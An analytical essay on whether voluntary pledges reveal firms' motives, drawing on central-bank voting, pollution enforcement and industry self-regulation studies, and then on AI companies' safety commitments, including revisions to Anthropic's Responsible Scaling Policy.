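Hansen and McMahon tested the idea behind Vickers's model, that policymakers are strictest at first, on the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members each vote publicly on interest rates. They compared members' votes in their first 18 meetings with their later votes, using 1,246 votes from 142 meetings between June 1997 and March 2009.

After their first 18 meetings, members were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher of the two rates under consideration. The estimate allows for fixed differences between members and for conditions at each meeting, so a change in the economy or a few unusually strict members cannot easily explain it. Members' votes changed mainly after the first year and did not shift again near the end of their terms.

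Learning on the job could produce the same pattern. A new member who finds the economic data hard to read will rely more on a general preference for high or low rates. If most members lean towards high rates, they will vote for high rates less often as they get better at reading the data, even if their preferences don't change. Hansen and McMahon show that a large enough improvement in expertise could account for a fall of about 9 points, almost exactly the size they found.

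They therefore estimated separately how accurately members judged the economy and how much evidence of inflation they needed before voting for the higher rate. They used a survey of financial institutions and the prices of interest-rate futures to measure what members could have known before each meeting. Accuracy hardly changed with experience, but the odds of an inflationary economy that members required before voting for the higher rate rose from 0.87 to 3.17, which is equivalent to a rise in probability from 47 to 76 per cent.

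The model also predicts that members who are more tolerant of inflation will change more, because they have more to gain from low expected inflation. When Hansen and McMahon divided members by how often they voted for the higher rate as veterans, the required odds rose from 0.33 to 1.58 for the stricter group and from 1.52 to 11.22 for the more tolerant one. The second increase is much larger, as predicted. Converted into probabilities, however, the increase is about 36 percentage points for the stricter group and 32 for the more tolerant one, so this part of the evidence depends on measuring toughness in odds, as the model does. The raw votes give the prediction some independent support, since votes for the higher rate fell by 13 percentage points more in the more tolerant group.

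Hansen and McMahon considered several other explanations:

- **Learning how the economy works.** Members who see the same data should come to agree more over time. Instead, their standards moved apart, and veterans were 16 percentage points more likely to dissent from the committee's decision.
- **Early conformity.** New members may hesitate to disagree with colleagues. But the committee encourages independent votes, and at least one member dissented in 64 per cent of meetings.
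- **Career plans.** The required odds rose in every group of members, whatever jobs they had held before or took afterwards.
- **Reappointment.** If anything, the stricter internal members were more likely to win a second term, so the wish for one is unlikely to have made members softer.

None of these checks reveals a member's motives, and the study does not measure how much the public's expectations changed after an individual vote. The result is therefore good evidence that members became less strict for reasons other than expertise, but weaker evidence that they had been strict in order to influence the public.

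The estimates also differ from Vickers's model on whether early toughness does harm. In simulations over five years, a committee whose new members signalled chose the wrong rate 4.0 times on average, compared with 6.3 times for one whose members did not. Signalling helped mainly because it made members from outside the Bank less reluctant to raise rates. In Vickers's model, by contrast, a policymaker who already dislikes inflation has to cut it too far. The simulations treat rates that are too high and too low as equally bad, so the benefit would be smaller for someone who worried more about unemployment.

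Hansen and McMahon suggest that new bank regulators could use the same approach. If regulators punished risky practices early, banks might avoid those practices later without further action from the regulators. That would work only if banks treated a penalty for one firm as a warning to the rest.

### One fine, many plants

Evidence from American paper mills suggests that firms learn from penalties imposed on others. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills using data from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its water pollution every month. State agencies regulated most of the mills, and regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency regulated the rest.

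Regulators imposed only 24 fines for the types of pollution in the study, against 423 recorded violations. The average fine was $48,000, so a mill that expected the average fine for one violation in 18 would have expected each violation to cost about $2,700. One aim of the study was to test whether mills revised such expectations when a regulator fined a neighbour.

In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about 64 per cent on average across all the mills in the same state. The estimated reduction in the second year was 27 per cent, but this was not statistically significant. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and that difference was not significant either.

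The main evidence for reputation is that fined and unfined mills responded similarly. If a fine worked only by hurting the offender, its neighbours would have had no reason to change. Shimshack and Ward argue that mills use a fine to update their estimate of what their own next violation will cost. The weaker response in the second year, if it is real, would also fit this account, provided that mills think a regulator's strictness can change. In the simplest models, a regulator's type never changes, so mills would have no reason to give an old fine less weight.

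Violations might also have fallen because regulators tend to act after an unusually bad spell, which would have ended anyway. The timing makes this less likely, because an unexplained rise in a mill's violations typically faded within about three months, while the fine for a violation came more than five months after it on average.

It is harder to rule out that the regulator became stricter in several ways at once. A new agency head might impose a fine and also phone every mill with a warning. The study controls for inspections and formal warnings, but its records do not cover informal ones. If mills received such calls, they would still be responding to the regulator's strictness, but the fine would explain only part of their response. With so few fines, a handful of such episodes could affect the estimate.

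The mills also reported their own pollution, so a fine might have led them to underreport it rather than reduce it. Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference between the violations mills reported with and without an inspector present, including in the year after a fine. They acknowledge that this check would not detect mills that cut their pollution only while the inspector was there.

Formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on their neighbours. Signalling models would predict this if a lenient regulator could issue a warning as easily as a strict one. But the data included only 44 such actions, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

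## Did firms that pledged early in other industries behave better?

In older voluntary programmes, firms that made pledges did not consistently behave better than firms that made none. In one study of American electricity companies, early joiners had significantly lower emissions than companies that stayed out, but late joiners did not. Part of the early joiners' advantage may have existed before they signed. Most of this evidence comes from American environmental programmes of the 1990s. Since 1987, many American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, so researchers can compare what firms promised with what they reported.

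Firms choose whether to pledge, so the gap between pledgers and other firms reflects both the programme's effect and differences in which firms join. Suppose members cut pollution by 6 per cent a year and other firms by 3 per cent. If the members would have managed 5 per cent anyway, the programme added only 1 percentage point. A regulator deciding whether to set up a similar programme needs to know that 1 point, but one deciding which firms to trust can use the whole 3-point gap, as long as future joiners resemble past ones. Most studies try to remove the effect of self-selection, although self-selection is what would make a pledge informative about a firm's type.

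### A code without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began in 1989, had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Firms had to adopt the procedures in the codes but could set their own targets. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size, so a firm could have complied by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The trade association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

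King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's releases by toxicity and compared the total with that expected of a facility of the same size in the same line of business. In 1990, firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members of the industry's self-regulation programme, as were large firms, well-known firms and those in dirtier branches of the industry.

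Both the firms that were in the programme in 1990 and those that joined over the next six years tended to be dirtier than those that stayed out. However, many of the first members did not decide separately to pledge. They already belonged to the trade association and would have had to leave it to avoid the programme, so their membership is weaker evidence of their motives than an independent pledge would be.

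After 1990, the average yearly reduction in emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members, which counts against the idea that firms with poor records joined sincerely, in order to improve. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. If so, it changed the behaviour of non-members more than that of members.

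Members also improved more slowly than others in their sector, but this result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms. That stricter method estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990. The study is therefore better evidence that membership did not speed up improvement than that membership slowed it.

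Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. To deal with self-selection, they used factors that should affect a company's decision to join but not pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates this with Dow Chemical. If local pressure forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme would become cheaper or more useful for the whole company. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member too, although nothing had changed there. If such plants later pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a plausible cause.

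They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution from all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase cancelled out between three and four years of that decline. A likely explanation is that firms used membership as a substitute for improvement. King and Lenox describe a shared code as a smoke screen that makes firms look alike to outsiders, an outcome known in signalling models as pooling.

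The method could mislead if pressure in New Jersey led a company to move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, because the programme's estimated effect would then include the effect of the move. The earlier version of the study, which covered fewer plants, found no significant average effect, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

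Both research teams measured routine pollution, although the programme was a response to the Bhopal accident. A firm could make a disaster less likely without reducing its everyday emissions. King and Lenox left out accidents because such events are too rare to show much about a single firm's performance.

### Early and late joiners

The Climate Challenge, a programme for American electricity companies, is a better test of whether the timing of a pledge matters, because companies signed agreements at different times. In the early 1990s, the Clinton administration was considering tradable emission permits. The industry negotiated the programme with the Department of Energy, hoping that voluntary cuts would make a law unnecessary. Each company chose its own commitment for the year 2000, reported its progress every year and could leave at any time without penalty.

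Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large companies' responses to a voluntary environmental programme. Sixty-two had helped to negotiate the programme and signed at its opening ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 stayed out. Between 1996 and 2000, carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity did not differ significantly between participants as a whole and outsiders. Early joiners emitted significantly less than outsiders, but late joiners did not.

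Delmas and Montes-Sancho interpret this as a relative reduction of 14.1 per cent for early joiners, compared with 1.6 per cent for all participants. The size of the effect is doubtful, however, because in their worked example a company that joins early goes from 0.69 to 0.204 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, a fall of about 70 per cent. Their listed controls also omit each company's emission rate before the programme, so early joiners may have been cleaner from the start without improving faster than the rest. An early signature would then still be useful evidence about a company, but it would not show that the company had changed its conduct after signing.

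Other differences between the companies support this reading. Early joiners had already invested the most in air pollution controls, followed by outsiders and then late joiners. Early joiners were also more often among the largest sellers in their state, spent more on dealing with regulators and operated in states whose members of Congress had stronger environmental voting records. These traits indicate low costs and strong political pressure, but they are weak evidence of whether a company would keep its word when nobody was watching. The Department of Energy had also suggested that early cuts might earn credit under a future law. Like Alcoa, companies that had already begun to cut emissions therefore had a financial reason to record their efforts quickly.

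Late joiners had different reasons to sign. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. By October 1996, the department was announcing that participants had promised almost half of the cuts the United States had pledged internationally. A company that joined after that could gain respectability from the early joiners' efforts and expect nobody to notice if it contributed nothing.

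The early joiners had reason to tolerate such companies, because they wanted to head off a law and the voluntary approach looked better when more companies took part. This fits the survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, in which modest voluntary steps weakened support for regulation most when the whole industry joined.

A regulator that looked only at whether a company had signed would have treated the 21 late joiners like the 62 early ones, and missed the extra information in the date of joining. If regulators had rewarded early joining, the date might soon have become less informative, because companies that planned to do nothing would have signed early too.

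Some climate pledges did not distinguish one firm from another because industry associations made them on behalf of whole industries. In 1995, for example, Germany's main industry associations promised to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from their 1990 level by 2005, and the government indicated that it would not introduce an energy tax.

### Did pledging bring lighter oversight?

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, which asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Of the 10,167 firms invited, 1,294 (13 per cent) accepted, and they accounted for 59 per cent of the releases in 1990. Most participants set themselves specific targets, but they were free to break their promises, according to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*.

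Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59.3 per cent among participants and by 42.9 per cent among other firms. This gap suggests that a pledge was good evidence of future cuts. It does not show how much the pledge itself contributed, because participants might have cut their releases anyway. Khanna and Damon credited the programme with significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna later argued that the effect disappears after allowing for changes over time.

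Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, asked whether firms joined the EPA's voluntary programme in the hope of fewer inspections. The EPA had said that it would neither relax enforcement for participants nor watch other firms more closely. Innes and Sam used data on 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. They found evidence that participants did receive less scrutiny, that firms joined partly because they expected this, and that the programme reduced pollution.

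Under this explanation, the firms that expected the most inspections had the most to gain from joining. A pledge would then show that a firm had reason to worry about the regulator, not that it had good motives. Innes and Sam also found that firms were more likely to join in states with larger environmental groups, but found no sign that firms joined to attract environmentally minded customers.

Lighter oversight may still have been a sensible response. To join, a firm had to write a plan for reducing its emissions, and it might find cheaper ways to cut them while writing it. It would then be more likely to obey the law and would need fewer inspections, whatever its motives had been. The signalling models leave out this effect because they assume that a pledge reveals a firm's costs without changing them.

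The combination of fewer inspections and lower pollution is harder to interpret because firms reported their own releases, and an inspector who visits less often has fewer chances to find a false report. Innes and Sam tried to account for many other influences on firms' decisions, but any study of this programme depends on the firms' own reports.

### Firms that report their own violations

A firm risks more by admitting it broke the law than by promising to do better than the law requires. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) describes how American companies that audited themselves and corrected violations could face significant fines for problems regulators might never have detected. This resembles the ratchet effect, because the regulator used firms' disclosures against them. Several states responded by keeping the results of such audits out of court, and in 1995 the EPA introduced incentives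 for firms that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators moved enforcement resources away from firms that reported their own violations, which they treated as a sign of good management. Firms that reported violations and committed to policing themselves then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified on average.

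However, in a 2008 version of the study, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these effects among facilities with clean compliance records and none among facilities with poor ones. A disclosure was therefore informative only when combined with a firm's history.

One possible reason is that a firm has more to gain from confessing if it expects to be caught. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 if an inspector finds it and 25 if the firm reports it. A firm with a clean record, which inspectors seldom visit, might face a 10 per cent chance of detection. Silence would cost it 10 on average, so reporting would cost it 15 more. A firm with a poor record might face a 50 per cent chance, so silence would cost it 50 on average and reporting would save it 25. An opportunistic firm with a poor record would confess as readily as a sincere one, so the regulator should learn little from the confession.

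Self-selection weakens these findings as evidence about the EPA's policy. A new manager who had already decided to clean up a plant might begin by reporting its old violations, and the plant would have improved without any incentive to disclose. This matters less to a regulator that only wants to know where to send its inspectors, since the report would still identify a plant that was about to improve. Fewer inspections could also lead to fewer recorded violations. The 2008 version partly addresses this problem by also reporting a decline in abnormal events that released toxic pollution.

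### Audits and the threat of punishment

Responsible Care originally had no outside checks, but from 2005 it required members to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared members with other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and correcting for self-selection. It found no discernible effect on average.

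The programme's codes may help explain this. If certifiers check whether a firm follows the required procedures, and those procedures set no limit on pollution, a firm can pass without polluting less.

Some evidence favours the programme. King's work with Lenox had found no benefit from the original version, but he took a more positive view in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* His later research with Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. This does not necessarily conflict with the certification study, because a plant can generate less waste without releasing less, for example if it also treats less of its waste.

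The chemical industry's own figures do not show whether audited firms behaved better, because they do not compare members with non-members. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. Since 2017, members' emissions of sulphur oxides had fallen by 45 per cent, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 per cent as more facilities reported them.

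King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies set standards for one another. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. That was a harsher penalty than expulsion from the chemical industry's trade association, after which a firm could still sell chemicals. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged the nuclear programme highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the programme also had fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between them, so its success cannot be credited to the threat of punishment alone.

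## What have early AI safety pledges, and governments' responses to them, shown?

Between 2023 and 2026, leading AI companies kept many safety pledges that required little sacrifice and weakened some that might have required a great deal. The early pledges carried no penalties and nobody was assigned to check them, so they resembled the first version of Responsible Care more than the nuclear industry's programme.

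### What companies did after signing

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to search their models for dangerous abilities, to reward outsiders who reported flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

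Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI met 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Apple 13.

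Companies scored best where keeping the promise suited them anyway or required nothing of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also advertises the models. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies had no models that produced either. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The average score for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

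The rarer acts are more informative, but they reflect more than a signatory's motives. Some signatories hardly develop their own models, so they had few weights to guard and little that a government would want to test.

A low score does not prove a breach, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence. Describing security in detail may help thieves, so a company's silence about it is weak evidence of neglect. Silence about rewards for reporting flaws is stronger evidence, since a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment covering these rewards, and the average was 34 per cent.

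The date of signing was informative, as it had been for the American electricity companies in the Climate Challenge. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. But six of those seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, and those six averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the average for the later group. The early signatories may have scored higher simply because most were large companies with many safety staff, though one exception is not enough to settle this.

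The study also does not measure what the companies were doing before they signed, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed their conduct.

### Promises too vague to break

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to compare these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the scores are low not only because the field is young.

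These scores measure companies' promises rather than their actions, and many of the promises were vague. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

An opportunistic firm can keep a vague pledge as easily as a sincere firm can, so a regulator would learn nothing about a firm's motives even from years without a breach.

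Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without publishing a list of changes or a justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a retreat from a sensible correction. Several companies measured their risks relative to those of competitors, which allows each company to lower its standards after others do, without breaking its commitments.

By the summer of 2026, the retreat from these pledges was more obvious. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June. The experts reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

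The Future of Life Institute nevertheless graded those four companies highest: Anthropic earned a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A company can retreat only from a pledge it has made, and four of the bottom five had not published a full safety framework. A regulator that only counted broken promises would therefore rank DeepSeek and Mistral above Anthropic.

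The grades depend partly on who assigns them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. The finding about pause pledges is less open to these objections, because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

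### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first framework of this kind. It defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic (2023) promised to stop training more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet the safeguards for the next level. It also committed to arranging its finances so that it could afford a pause.

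Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own to do so. It expected most later changes to its rules to be "incremental". It could imagine loosening them substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and then only after consulting governments.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, addressed to British policymakers, Anthropic also presented its commitment to pause as evidence of its intentions, describing it as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

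The promise weakened in stages. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the second version, from October 2024, widened the emergency clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Yet in March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

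Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now recommendations. The company has since made smaller revisions, and the table compares the first version with version 3.4, which was current in July.

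| Question | September 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards fall behind? | Pause training or delay release | Report the risks and the reasons for going ahead; "strongly consider" a pause |
| What if rivals are less careful? | Keep the rules except in an extreme emergency | No firm promise to delay unless Anthropic has a clear lead |
| What if rivals are equally careful? | Keep the rules | Match or exceed their safeguards, with delays if necessary |
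| What does the company publish? | Test results, where possible | A risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals |

The right-hand column's promises to delay apply only to models that could automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. They don't cover a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. The company must also judge for itself whether it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

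### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had failed to show clearly whether a model was dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high. Second, the American political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could implement some of the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

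Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Duffy and Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, argued that the company had always been free to revise it. The 2023 text supports this, since it set out a procedure for updates that required board approval. Karnofsky also thought the old promise distorted the company's judgement. Staff were under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had could have forced Anthropic to stop work.

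That pressure would exist whenever a firm itself measures whether its promise has been triggered. Suppose a pause would be expensive and the test results are ambiguous. Even an honest team will find it easier to accept the reading that avoids the pause, and an outsider who sees only the conclusion cannot tell how hard the team looked for evidence of the other reading. A weaker promise reduces the temptation, but it also means the firm will do less if the results are alarming.

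Critics replied that people had not understood the policy as one Anthropic could revise. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this. One critic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times. If so, some of the company's reputation rested on informal assurances that were stronger than the text. A regulator that relied on the text alone would have known there was a procedure for updates, but would have found little in the 2023 version to suggest that competition between companies would be reason enough to use it.

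Williams and Freund at first viewed the revision negatively but came to view it more favourably. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty about this to a promise the company would not keep. They also noted that the company had not lowered any existing safeguard. Their main worries were that a risk report would alarm the public far less than a pause, that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own work.

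The rules on outside review support that last worry. Anthropic must let an independent expert assess a risk report only if the report both covers a model that could automate AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has also been able to request a review.

### What should an observer infer?

The change has at least three possible explanations. Anthropic may have been an opportunist that enjoyed the credit for its promise and dropped the promise before keeping it required much sacrifice. It may have been sincere but found that it could not meet the required standards. Or it may have intended all along to pause only if its rivals did the same.

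Suppose that in 2023 an observer thought there was a 40 per cent chance that Anthropic was a committed firm, meaning one that would keep its promise whatever its rivals did, and a 20 per cent chance of each of the three alternatives. Suppose also that the chance of Anthropic withdrawing the promise by 2026 was 5 per cent if it was committed, 90 per cent if it was an opportunist, and 80 per cent in each of the other two cases. After the withdrawal, the probability that Anthropic is committed falls from 40 to 4 per cent, while the probability that it is an opportunist rises from 20 to 35 per cent and that of each other explanation rises from 20 to 31 per cent.

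The withdrawal is therefore strong evidence about how far anyone can rely on such a promise, but weak evidence about why the company made it. An observer who had never believed the promise would learn very little from its withdrawal. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that he never had faith in the policy and asking only that other people update their views.

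The explanation that the promise was purely conditional fits the 2024 text better than the 2023 text, in which Anthropic refused to treat competitors' behaviour as an excuse. The condition also had not clearly failed when Anthropic withdrew the promise. The company wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, a responsible developer pausing while others pressed on without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected that situation to arise.

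It is also doubtful that the promise was impossible to keep. Anthropic may have been unable to protect its models against the best-equipped states, but it had promised to pause in that case, and a company can always stop training. Anthropic chose not to keep its word because it decided that doing so would do more harm than good, which may have been the right decision for the public. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, by contrast, an honest firm breaks its word only when it has no way to keep it.

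Opportunism explains why Anthropic acted before the stricter safeguards fell due. But an opportunist could have quietly left the promise in place, enjoyed the credit for longer and reported that each new model fell just below the threshold. Announcing the change early damaged Anthropic's reputation before it gained anything from the extra freedom. California's SB 53 may also have supplied a motive, because it makes revising a framework legally safer than breaking it, but Anthropic says it meets such duties through separate documents.

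In the standard models, a sincere firm has good motives and always keeps its promises, but this case shows that the two traits can be separate. A company that sincerely wants to reduce risk may still abandon a promise when it concludes that the promise no longer serves that purpose. A regulator might reasonably trust such a company's aims and still refuse to rely on its commitments, especially when the company decides for itself what serves the public.

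A company's decision-makers can also change, so different people may have to decide whether to keep a promise, even if everyone who wrote it meant it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

### Pledges kept and pledges missed

Anthropic did keep an earlier and more limited part of its policy. It had promised stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 it activated them for the relevant models, although it was not certain the models were dangerous enough to need them. The safeguards include programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these programs.

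The company said the safeguards came at "reasonable costs", so they are weaker evidence of sincerity than a pause would have been. An opportunistic company might also have accepted moderate costs to protect a valuable reputation, like the opportunistic firms that keep their word in the first period of the pledge game.

Anthropic had also narrowed its obligations shortly before they took effect. In the first version of the policy, it committed to define the tests for the fourth safety level before training any model of the third. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May, the month it activated the new safeguards, it decided that its security no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that such thefts contributed little to the risks in question. Both changes have plausible justifications and appear in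 Anthropic's public record of revisions. But an observer who checked only whether the company met the standard in force would have missed them.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The number made the promise look easier to check. In May 2024 the team responsible broke up, and *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that share.

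The number made the promise precise, but outsiders could not verify it because only OpenAI could see how it divided its computing power. The company immediately gained whatever credit the announcement brought, while outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people who knew the team talked to a reporter. A quarterly figure confirmed by an auditor would have revealed it much sooner. The promise also had four years to run, so until the end, the company could have said the computing power was still to come.

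Companies also need computing power to build and sell their products, so this pledge became more expensive to keep as demand grew. Anthropic's scanning programs probably became cheaper to run relative to the company's income. The two cases fit the models' prediction that firms keep promises while the cost is modest and break them when the gain from doing so is large. Because there are only two companies, and different people were in charge of each decision, the cases illustrate that prediction but do not test it.

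### Governments with hidden preferences

Companies made these pledges without knowing whether governments would follow with laws. The signatories of the White House commitments said they would keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Anthropic hoped that its policy would inspire lawmakers, and that clear signs of danger would later persuade governments to require similar safeguards from everyone.

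Suppose that keeping a pledge costs a firm 2, but saves it 5 if a law later requires the same thing. A firm that cares only about profit keeps the pledge as long as it thinks the chance of a law is above 40 per cent. If its estimate falls from 60 to 20 per cent, it drops the pledge, although its motives have not changed. A regulator that sees a firm withdraw a pledge is therefore learning partly about the firm's motives and partly about how likely the firm thinks a law is.

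The US government gave companies reason to lower their estimate of how likely regulation was. The Biden administration backed the voluntary commitments of 2023 with an executive order on AI, which the government later rescinded. By February 2026, Anthropic described a political climate that put competitiveness and growth first, with little federal progress on safety. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept its existing safeguards, so its behavior didn't quite fit either a firm that only wanted to head off a law or one that cared about the public. Rivals were also improving quickly at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the general retreat from safety pledges was a response to politics.

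In the same week that Anthropic revised its safety policy, the American government threatened the company for keeping restrictions on its models. Duffy and Eadicicco report that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to relax its safeguards or lose a $200 million contract and face what amounted to a government blacklist. According to a person familiar with the talks, the company would not give way on the use of its models to control weapons or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans. It is not clear that the ultimatum had anything to do with the policy change.

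In most signalling models, the regulator rewards safety. If it punishes safety instead, keeping a restriction is better evidence of a firm's motives, because the firm cannot be doing so to win the regulator's favour. The contract was small for Anthropic, which raised $65 billion in a single funding round, but a blacklist could have cost it much more. The evidence is still not conclusive, because AI researchers publicly applauded the refusal, and their approval helps a company that competes to hire them. The Future of Life Institute noted in July that Anthropic's limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons remained, but its reviewers criticised the company for other military work.

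Unlike Washington, California, New York and the European Union began to require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks or something similar. Anthropic credits voluntary policies, including its own, with helping to shape these rules. The early pledges thus helped produce laws, but the laws took up the part that was least demanding for companies, which was writing down how they would manage risk. None of the pledges to pause became a general legal duty.

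By autumn 2026 the federal government was again collecting voluntary promises, through a safety accord that six companies signed with President Trump. In November, California sued OpenAI. A company trying to infer how strictly it would be treated therefore had to consider several governments with different preferences. It had much more reason to keep its pledges if it expected California or Brussels to prevail than if it watched only Washington.

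### Do calls for regulation prove good motives?

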